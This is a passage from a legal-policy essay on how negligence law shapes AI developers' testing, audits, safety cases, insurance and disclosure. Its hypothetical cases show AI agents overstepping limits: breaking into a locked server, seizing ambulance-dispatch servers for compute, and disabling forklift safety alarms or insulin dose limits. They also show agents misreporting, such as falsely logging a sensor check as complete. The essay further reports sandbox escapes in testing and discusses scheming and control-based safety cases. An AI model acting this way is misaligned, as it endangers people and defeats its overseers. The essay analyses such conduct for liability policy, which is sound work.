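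A level 2 audit would be the most useful in a negligence case. The auditors repeat some of the company's tests, read its records and interview staff about how they really make decisions. At level 1, the auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them, so a pass would add little to the company's own evidence about its internal conduct.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the hospital agent, the main claim might be that it can safely install updates on hospital servers. To support that claim, the developer would list each way the agent could hurt a patient, explain why each is unlikely, and attach the test results that support the explanation. A jury could then see what the developer believed on the day of release and why. The patient's lawyers would search the same document for the weakest step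 in the argument.

According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), these arguments come in three types. Applied to the hospital agent, they are:

- **Inability.** The agent could not get into the closed server if it tried.
- **Control.** It might try, but locks and alarms would stop it before anyone was hurt.
- **Alignment.** It would not try.

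An influential 2024 safety case by Balesni and colleagues assumes that the model is misaligned and does not use the third argument. That is prudent while models can recognise tests. Propensity evaluations are still useful to a developer that relies on control, because they show how often its control measures will have to work.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* also found a gap in an inability argument, which held that a model cannot cause harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) unless it is aware of its situation and able to act by stealth. Nobody had proved that every route to harm requires both, but the complete case closed the gap by listing the routes and adding controls. The hospital agent shows why such a gap matters, because it used the password without stealth.

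*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) contends that AI developers' version of the safety case has drifted from established safety engineering, in which the argument begins during development and continues after deployment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology. A case written in March may describe a model that no longer exists in June. That is a good reason to state when the case expires, but it hardly justifies releasing a model without one.

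### Abilities, access and autonomy

The law requires more care as the expected harm rises, and that harm depends on what a model can do, what it has access to and whether anyone is monitoring it. These factors multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent tries to get round a restriction 100 times a year and succeeds in 10% of attempts. Staff stop half of the successes in time, and each of the others costs $10,000 on average. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so even a perfect level 1 audit would cost more than it saved for that agent alone.

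A better model succeeds in half of its attempts. It works unsupervised at night and has access to heart monitors, which raises the average loss to $100,000. The expected loss rises a hundredfold to $5 million a year. A $1 million audit would be worth buying if it prevented more than a fifth of that loss.

Restoring supervision would halve the loss, and removing access to the monitors would cut it by nine tenths. Either might be cheaper than the audit. The Future of Life Institute's bill similarly sets controls according to how autonomously a model works. A model that works interactively under a person's direction should let that person approve each action. One that works under supervision needs live monitoring and a way to intervene. One that works alone within a limited field needs preset limits, continued monitoring and a way to stop it.

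A developer's easiest defence is that its model is too weak to do the damage. Once the model is capable enough, the developer has to prove instead that its controls work, and a more capable model may be better at getting round them.

The following four developers are invented. Each has a serious testing programme with one weakness.

### Developer A omits a rival's test

Developer A sells an agent that manages heating and ventilation in apartment buildings. Before release, A tests the agent for deception and unauthorised access, red-teams it, and gives an outside company three weeks to test it, as the leading laboratories do. Six months before the release, a rival published a test of whether an agent reports that it could not finish a job after a tool breaks, but A never ran it. Four months after the release, a carbon monoxide sensor fails, the agent records the sensor check as complete, and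 the gas poisons a tenant.

The tenant can point out that a rival's test for this very fault already existed, and that 1,000 runs would probably have cost less than $2,000 in computing. Her expert can run the rival's scenarios on A's model. If the agent lies in 40 of the 1,000 runs, A will have trouble arguing that the test would have made no difference. Following custom does not by itself excuse A. Mukherjee and Chang argue that failing to red-team can be evidence of carelessness, since the industry recognises red-teaming as best practice. Their argument hardly helps the tenant, because A did red-team and one rival's test is not yet a best practice.

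A's best answer is that researchers publish far more tests than any company can run, and that the tenant picked out the one that mattered after learning what went wrong. If 300 tests appear in a year and each takes $20,000 of staff time to adapt, running them all would cost $6 million. This is a good argument, but only if A had some sensible way of choosing which tests to run.

The case would probably depend on A's records of that choice. If its engineers read the rival's report and reasonably concluded that their own deception tests covered the same fault, A could well win. If nobody at A read what rivals published, its argument that it made a choice would fail. A judge would almost certainly leave this to the jury, and the tenant would be slightly more likely to win because of the test's low price.

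Suppose instead that the rival published its test ten days before A's release. Few jurors would blame A for launching without it. But if A runs the agent on its own servers, A could have used the test at any time in the next four months, so the tenant would do better to challenge A's conduct after the launch.

### Developer B trains the model to pass

Developer B makes an agent that directs forklifts in warehouses. In 1,000 test runs with a demanding quota, the agent switched off a truck's speed limiter 12 times. B's engineers retrained the model on the same scenarios until it passed all 1,000, and B released it without anyone finding out why the agent had switched off the limiter. In a customer's warehouse, the agent leaves the speed limiter alone but silences a proximity alarm to meet its quota, and a forklift crushes a worker's foot.

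B cannot claim that the danger was unforeseeable, because it had already seen the agent disable safety equipment under pressure in its own test. B's final pass is very weak evidence of safety, because a model trained on one set of scenarios may have learned only to leave speed limiters alone. Something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026, after staff had blocked only the weaknesses they knew about.

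B will reply that retraining is the normal way to correct a model and that nobody can reliably trace a tendency to its cause. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work. B is right that the law should not require a full explanation. The worker would be unwise to ask for one, because he would then have to prove that B could have found it. He should argue that B had to either check whether the retraining worked for other safety devices or keep the agent away from safety settings.

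So the most important fact is that B did not test the retrained model on scenarios it had not used in training. A judge would readily leave the case to a jury, and B is probably the easiest of the four developers for jurors to condemn. If messages show that a manager knew the pass meant little, the worker could also ask for punitive damages. A level 2 audit might have caught the problem, since its auditors examine training logs and check for selective use of favourable results.

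The outcome could change if B had asked people who had not seen the retraining to write new scenarios with other alarms and limits, and the agent had passed 2,000 runs of them. The old failure rate of 1.2% would have produced about 24 failures, so B could fairly say that the tendency had become much rarer. The worker might still get to a jury, but B would have a good chance of winning.

### Developer C tests only its public product

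Developer C's public chatbot has passed a level 1 audit. To speed up their work, C's researchers give internet access to a newer model that nobody has tested for misalignment. The model looks for more computing power and takes over an ambulance dispatch service's servers. The dispatch system stalls, an ambulance arrives late, and a man dies.

C's careful work on its chatbot is nearly irrelevant because a different model caused the death. Brundage and colleagues warn that a level 1 audit gives little assurance about a company's internal deployments, and want audits to cover them.

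The man's family would argue that C left out the tests where they mattered most, after many public warnings. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face break-in had also escaped from internal sandboxes during other testing. By late August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems in pre-deployment tests. C could have waited a few days, or given its model saved copies of web pages to work with, with little loss to the public in either case.

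C can fairly argue that it has to use a new model somewhere to learn about it, and that use by its own staff is safer than a public release. It could add that a short alignment test might have missed this behaviour. The family can avoid that dispute over causation by basing its claim on the internet access instead of the missing test. The outcome then depends largely on whether anyone was watching the model and could have cut it off. C has a real defence if it had a working alarm and its staff responded within minutes, but almost none if the model ran unwatched all weekend.

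A judge would probably send the case to a jury, since the ordinary duty of care covers a stranger's death. Negligence is the family's most secure claim because C had not sold or distributed the model.

Suppose instead that the ambulance arrives in time, but the dispatch service spends $3 million investigating and rebuilding its systems. C's conduct is just as careless, but unless the model damaged the service's property, the loss is purely financial, and a judge would probably dismiss the negligence claim before a jury heard about C's testing.

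### Developer D publishes weights that others retrain

Developer D publishes the weights of a general-purpose model for anyone to download. D's tests show that the model will not change the dose limit on an insulin pump without a doctor's approval. A start-up retrains the model over a weekend on 5,000 examples of quick, obliging customer service. The examples contain nothing dangerous, but the retraining makes the model less cautious. The start-up's health assistant then raises a patient's dose limit without a doctor's approval to reach a blood sugar target, and she suffers brain damage.

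The patient can sue the start-up, which did not test its own version, but the start-up may have no money. She would argue against D that people download weights to retrain them, so D tested a version that many users would never run. Ramakrishnan points out that anyone with modest technical skill can remove a published model's safeguards. D could have retrained a few copies on ordinary tasks and repeated its tests on them. When a developer may release the weights, the Future of Life Institute's bill expressly lists tests of whether retraining can remove safeguards.

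D will blame the start-up, which changed the model and chose to connect it to insulin pumps. It might cite *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), in which California's highest court refused to hold makers of valves and pumps for warships liable for asbestos parts that other companies had made. Ramakrishnan, who cites the case, doubts that any court would hold a developer strictly liable when a university carelessly retrains its model for medical diagnosis and the developer had no reason to expect carelessness. The patient can reply that D's own model harmed her, and that she claims D was itself careless rather than strictly liable. D's better argument may be that open weights let independent researchers study a model's safety, a benefit that negligence law can take into account.

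D could also ask what it should have done if a test had produced a bad result. Researchers have not yet found a reliable way to make safeguards survive retraining, so D could only have warned users, limited the release or withheld the weights. The patient's most practical theory is that D should have warned users. A court might presume that the start-up would have heeded a warning that ordinary retraining could remove the model's caution around medical devices.

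The result probably depends on how easily ordinary retraining removes the safeguard. If three of five retrained copies lose the safeguard, D should have discovered this. If removing it takes an unusual combination of data and settings, D can say that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem. The case is less certain to reach a jury than those against the other three developers, because a judge might rule that D owed no duty for what others did with its model. Courts have held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. Most judges would probably still let the claim go ahead, because this retraining was routine. The Future of Life Institute's bill would strengthen the patient's position, because it does not count routine retraining as a "substantial alteration" and would make D prove that such an alteration had occurred and had caused the harm.

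D has a stronger defence if the person who retrained the model was a criminal who wanted to tamper with pumps, because D could argue that the criminal's choice broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers the same defence for jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. It suggests that the developer would have to prove who the user was, that the user jailbroke the model, and possibly that the safeguards had been sufficient. D may be unable to identify someone who downloaded its weights anonymously, and if D had to prove that its safeguards were sufficient, the court would again have to examine its testing.

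Even so, a judge would be more likely to end this version of the case by finding no duty. The patient's best precedent would be *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory working with anthrax must take reasonable care to keep it from criminals. The comparison with anthrax is weak for a model that can change the settings on an insulin pump, but it would be much stronger for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

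## How the prospect of liability changes what laboratories test and record

The patient's best evidence against the hospital agent's developer was the developer's own test record, which showed one break-in in four hundred runs. If the developer had never run the test, the patient might still have won, because courts hold a developer to what an expert would have known, but she would have had to prove what the test would have shown. A developer therefore has a legal reason to test, but also a legal reason to avoid testing thoroughly enough to produce evidence against itself.

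Developers get contradictory advice about what to record. Kierans and colleagues tell them to document every capability they discover and every safety measure they take, because such records can prove due care. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes contrary advice from FindLaw, a legal information website, whose cautionary example is an engineer who emails his supervisor about a possible design flaw. The paper argues that developers will tend to suppress such documentation unless the law requires it.

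*Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) was a California case about a Pinto that burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and Ford could have protected it for a few dollars a car. The appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages. Ford had to pay them because it sold the car after seeing the results, not because it ran the tests. But a lawyer advising a company before a test can't be sure that its managers will fix whatever problems the test finds, and it is easier to tell engineers to record less.

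### When it pays not to know

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analyses how liability affects a company that does not yet know how dangerous its activity is. The company decides whether to find out, and then how much to spend on precautions.

In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is dangerous. A dangerous agent will cause $100 million of harm unless the developer adds a safeguard costing $15 million. A $1 million test would settle whether the agent is dangerous. The table gives the developer's expected cost.

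| Developer's choice | Strict liability | Negligence, judged on what it knew | Negligence, judged on what it should have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, no safeguard | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| No test, safeguard anyway | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Test, and add the safeguard if needed | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm its model causes, so testing is its cheapest option. If a court asks only whether the developer was careful given what it knew, not testing is cheapest. For example, if a safeguard costs $15 million and, without a test, would be expected to prevent only $10 million of harm, the developer is not careless to leave it out and owes nothing. Testing becomes cheapest again if the court also asks whether the developer should have run the test.

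*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises Shavell's conclusion that strict liability leads to the socially best amount of investigation and care, but that the result under negligence depends on the details of the rule. The expert standard in *Borel* puts American law closest to the last column of the table, so in theory that standard gives developers a good reason to test.

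However, the $10 million in that column assumes that every victim can prove her case. If only one in five could, skipping the test would cost the developer $2 million on average, less than the $2.5 million it would spend on testing and fixing the fault. A plaintiff who must prove every link between a missing test and her injury could well face odds like that.

### The example of toxic chemicals

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that chemical manufacturers were choosing not to research the harms of their products. No toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals on the market, and she partly blamed the rules on causation. Under those rules, people who develop cancer decades after exposure need research linking the chemical to the disease. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, and if it does none, probably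 nobody else will. It also has the most to lose from the research, because any risk it finds gives plaintiffs evidence, and even an exemplary testing programme does not reliably protect it from liability.

Wagner distinguishes what science cannot find out from what nobody has paid to find out. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to expose three million animals and compare them with three million unexposed ones, keeping the rodents for up to two years. The same arithmetic applies to AI test runs that show no failures, but three million runs of an AI agent cost about $5.5 million at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price and require no animals. More of the ignorance about AI agents is therefore avoidable, at least for situations that testers think to include.

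She makes an exception to her argument for injuries that appear immediately, because victims can usually prove what caused them without the manufacturer's research. The hospital agent's break-in fits this exception, since the server's logs would show the login. A chatbot that slowly deepens a user's delusions is more like a toxic chemical, because the family has to separate the chatbot's influence from the illness to prove what caused the harm. That is harder when the developer has never studied long conversations.

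Ramakrishnan thinks such incentives are especially worrying in AI because the companies that build frontier models also have most of the expertise needed to understand their dangers. Regulators can demand tests or information from makers of cars and chemicals, but he sees no comparable regime for AI. California's SB 53 and the European code now provide part of one.

He also doubts that strict liability would solve the problem. Evidence that a developer knew of a danger could still lead to punitive damages, and evidence that its model caused the harm would become more damaging to the developer, because causation would be most of what a plaintiff had to prove. In his example, a developer chooses between running a model on its own servers, where it can log what users do, and publishing the weights. If a criminal uses the published model in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to prove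 which model was used. Under strict liability, the developer therefore benefits from choosing the release that leaves less evidence. It also benefits under negligence, but there a jury can decide that publishing the weights was itself careless.

This is compatible with Shavell because the two make different assumptions. In the example above, strict liability encourages testing because the developer pays for the harm whether or not it tested. Ramakrishnan considers cases in which testing makes the developer more likely to have to pay. Strict liability should therefore work better for the hospital agent than for stolen or published weights.

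Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* finds that strict liability can lead sellers to test too much or too little when nobody could have known about a harm before the first customers suffered it. A seller may test too much in secret, hoping to fix or withdraw the product before the public notices, or too little, for fear that a whistle-blower will leak a bad result. SB 53's protection for some employees who report catastrophic risks is valuable, but by Lee's reasoning it could also give a developer who fears leaks a reason to test less.

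### Lawsuits as a source of information

*An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (Jacob and Shapira, 2022) makes the best case that negligence law reveals hidden risks. In the 1990s, doctors' organisations in several countries asked to be judged under strict liability instead of negligence, even though this seemed to make it easier for patients to win. Jacob and Shapira's explanation is that insurance pays the damages but cannot restore a doctor's reputation. Future patients learn from a finding of negligence that the doctor fell below professional standards, whereas under strict liability they learn only that the treatment caused harm.

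A negligence suit against an AI developer examines what the developer tested, what it found and who approved the release. Customers, regulators and potential employees can use that information. In *Informational Properties of Liability Regimes*, Fluet and Mungan conclude from a formal economic model that where findings of liability are unusual, the reputational damage they cause weakens the case for strict liability. Ramakrishnan cites several studies that found reputational damage deters companies more than the money they pay, and another that found private litigators helped start car recalls.

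The AI lawsuits have revealed less than this theory might suggest. The Washington Post had reported the rushed testing of GPT-4o a year before the Raines sued. OpenAI published its own timeline of the Hugging Face break-in, and California's complaint attributes its figure of more than 80 losses of control to OpenAI's admissions to the state. *Garcia* settled before trial. Jacob and Shapira want judges to consider the public value of information before they seal documents or enforce secret settlements, which would be sensible in the coordinated ChatGPT cases.

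A lawsuit can reveal only information that exists. A developer that expects a trial to make its test records public has another reason not to create embarrassing ones. Negligence suits are therefore much better at exposing a warning that managers ignored than a danger that nobody at the company investigated.

### Harm too large to pay for

Ramakrishnan makes a separate argument for negligence, based on disasters that would bankrupt the developer. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of damage and can buy one of three safety regimes. The developer cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is far smaller than the public's.

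| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of disaster | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

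Under strict liability, the developer stops at the basic regime. Under negligence, a developer that meets the standard of care pays no damages even if a disaster occurs. If courts require the advanced regime, the developer will choose it, because it can spend $50 million and avoid liability, while the basic regime has an expected cost of $60 million. Negligence therefore works better than strict liability in this case.

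But the Hand formula would require the comprehensive regime, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. The developer would compare $200 million for the comprehensive regime with $60 million for the basic one, choose the basic one and risk the lawsuit. Negligence does no better here than strict liability when the court sets the standard correctly.

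Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes, depending on how closely courts follow the reductions in risk. His figures don't support that for the comprehensive regime, because no verdict could make it worth $200 million to this company. The incentive to adopt the advanced regime depends on a fairly predictable jury. If jurors would excuse the basic regime one time in five, the basic regime's expected cost falls to $50 million and the developer gains nothing by upgrading to the advanced one.

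Negligence would give a somewhat wider range of companies reason to buy the comprehensive regime. If that regime were the legal standard, a developer would buy it if the company had more than $30 billion to lose, compared with more than $37.5 billion under strict liability. The leading developers are worth more than either figure, but the same problem returns when the possible loss is larger. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and no AI company could pay for another pandemic on that scale.

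Ramakrishnan's less formal argument is more persuasive. Under negligence, but not strict liability, a company's lawyer can tell its executives that better testing might save the company after a disaster. He also points out that, under either rule, a developer that has already caused a ruinous loss may take greater risks while the case is pending, since only a very profitable new model could save it.

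### What insurance does to testing

Insurance can discourage a company from testing its product, because the results could raise its premium. Suppose an insurer charges $10 million to cover an untested agent. After a test, it would charge $1 million for a safe agent and $91 million for a dangerous one. If one agent in ten is dangerous, the average premium is still $10 million, but a cautious company may prefer to skip the test and pay a fixed amount. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call the uncertainty about the premium "classification risk". They show that, under both strict liability and negligence, this risk can outweigh the benefit of knowing which precautions to take. The effect should be weaker for a large developer, whose investors can spread their risks.

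Insurers could remove the temptation to skip testing by refusing to cover untested agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. Other insurers may refuse to cover the risk at all. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion leaves the AI company to bear its own losses, which gives it more reason to investigate the risks but leaves victims with less money to claim if the company goes bankrupt.

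Experience with cyber insurance suggests that insurers don't always encourage openness. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that insurers and policyholders who want to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. Companies then bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, so others cannot learn from them. California also bars insurance for punitive damages, so a developer there would have to pay any that resulted from a damning memo.

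### What laboratories have changed

Several developers have changed their testing since the first lawsuits and the incidents of 2026, and the order of events is some evidence of why they did.

| Change | Date | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published a test of longer conversations about self-harm | August 2025 | Garcia's suit against Character.AI, but not the Raines' suit against OpenAI |
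| OpenAI required an alignment test before staff could use a model, and extended monitoring | By September 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in and a letter from fifteen states |
| Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations | October 2026 | Its discovery that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites |
| OpenAI began monitoring every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models | October 2026 | Outside testers' discovery that it had not monitored such runs |

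Little of this looks like a direct response to a lawsuit. OpenAI published its test of longer conversations when it released GPT-5, 19 days before the Raines sued. It had promised that spring to test for sycophancy, soon after it withdrew the GPT-4o update amid public ridicule. Anthropic acted on its own findings, and OpenAI acted on those of outside testers from METR and Redwood Research.

Companies can respond to lawsuits they merely expect, though, and OpenAI's lawyers would certainly have noticed *Garcia*. Publicity and regulation added pressure, since the Hugging Face break-in was international news and SB 53 was already in force. Because all these pressures arrived within a year or so, nobody can say how much of any change liability caused.

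Published testing covered catastrophic risks first and mental health later. If damages had been developers' main concern, they would probably have concentrated early on physical injuries to ordinary users, which courts compensate, and much less on unauthorised access that causes only financial loss. This suggests that their own concerns and those of governments shaped most of the early testing, while liability may have contributed more to the newer work on mental health. Ramakrishnan notes that several developers now monitor conversations for signs of distress.

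The companies' reports are also evidence against the most pessimistic version of Wagner's argument. A developer that cared only about lawsuits would be unlikely to search 481 million transcripts for misconduct and publish what it found. But this evidence is one-sided, because outsiders can see the reports companies publish and can't see which tests they decided not to run.

### Strict liability and shared liability

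The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill that would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for disasters. It covers 100 deaths or 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries can accumulate over twelve months, so a developer could not avoid liability by treating the harm from one faulty update as 300 separate incidents. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole loss, with a right to recover a share from the others. Developers could not use contracts to make their customers pay instead.

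Strict liability would spare victims from proving that a missing test was careless, and Porcaro values it because juries would not have to decipher cutting-edge research. But the bill does not require developers to hold insurance or set money aside, so the $5 billion company in Ramakrishnan's example would still stop at the basic regime. The bill also keeps existing negligence claims, so test records could still support punitive damages.

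A 2025 Rhode Island bill went further in one respect because it did not require a disaster. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) explains that a developer would have been liable to people who were not users if its model did something that would count as negligence or intentional wrongdoing by a human, however careful the developer had been. The hospital patient could have relied on such a law, but the Future of Life Institute's bill would probably not cover an incident that killed only one person.

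If one frontier developer caused a loss that it could not cover, Friedman would make the others pay the rest in proportion to their riskiness. American states already make insurance companies contribute when another insurer fails. Under Friedman's rule, each developer would have a reason to check on its competitors and share useful safety research with them.

Eight developers with $5 billion each would together risk $40 billion, enough to justify the comprehensive regime even under strict liability. But the company choosing the regime would still lose only its own $5 billion, so its rivals would have to persuade, pay or pressure it. They could not judge its testing without seeing records that it has strong commercial reasons to withhold. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from factors such as computing power and revenue, but if a formula used only those, better tests would not lower a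 developer's estimated riskiness. The proposal is still worth developing because it is one of the few that would increase the money available to victims of a very large disaster.

### Protecting test records

Legislators could instead reduce the company's legal risk from testing by keeping some of its records out of court. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, explain why this might produce more information. Suppose a $5 million test has an 80% chance of a good result, which would add $10 million in profit, and a 20% chance of a bad one, which would cost $30 million if customers heard about it. Leaving aside what customers infer from silence, a company that may keep quiet expects to gain $8 million before paying for the test, so it runs it. A company that must publish expects to gain only $2 million, which is less than the test costs, so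 it doesn't.

They find that either rule can be better for society, including when companies are liable for negligence. Forced disclosure reveals more of what companies know but gives them less reason to find out more. SB 53 carries some of this risk because it requires developers to publish summaries of their assessments without specifying which tests to run. However, the economic model covers only harm to customers. The hospital patient never chose the agent, so a favourable report that attracted more hospitals would not necessarily help her.

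A broad privilege for test records would be a mistake because it would hide the one break-in in four hundred runs and much of the patient's evidence that the developer knew of the danger. American law on air crashes offers a better approach. It bars the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions from damages suits but lets the parties use its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's frank analysis of an incident, if the developer shared it with the government, while keeping transcripts and test results available to plaintiffs.

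*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a government database that accepts voluntary, anonymised incident reports and returns advice on good practice. That would help developers learn from one another with little harm to victims, but it would do little to reassure a developer afraid of what its next test will find. Legislators could reduce that fear by ruling out punitive damages based on a test result if the developer promptly reported the result and took reasonable steps in response. Victims could still use the result to claim compensation.

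### Requiring the tests

If the law requires testing, companies can't choose to stay ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if the government could perfectly control what companies investigate, it should also make them disclose the results. But they doubt that regulators know enough to control this perfectly, and give bicycles as an example. American manufacturers must test the brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Similarly, a statute that specified today's test for a locked server could leave out the restrictions that agents get round next year.

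Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, argued for using liability and regulation together. Regulators lack knowledge, while companies can escape liability because nobody sues them or they cannot pay. A regulator can therefore set a minimum, and the threat of liability can encourage companies to go beyond it when they know more than the regulator.

Ramakrishnan reaches much the same view of AI, and suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to investigate harmful incidents, or that cause harm without having hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors might also have to pay personally if the company had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, likewise wants liability rules that make companies investigate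 what they have chosen not to know. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and independent experts or officials to check that they do so competently.

The independent check matters because a company can easily satisfy a requirement to produce documents. AI Frontiers warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce documents instead of making their systems safer. A good law would require developers to test for misalignment in the uses they sell their systems for, let outsiders choose some of the tests, and allow its detailed requirements to be updated without new legislation. Under such a law, the hospital agent's developer could not have declined to test for the kind of break-in that occurred once in four hundred runs. It would still have had to decide whether to release the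 agent, and a jury could still find that decision careless.
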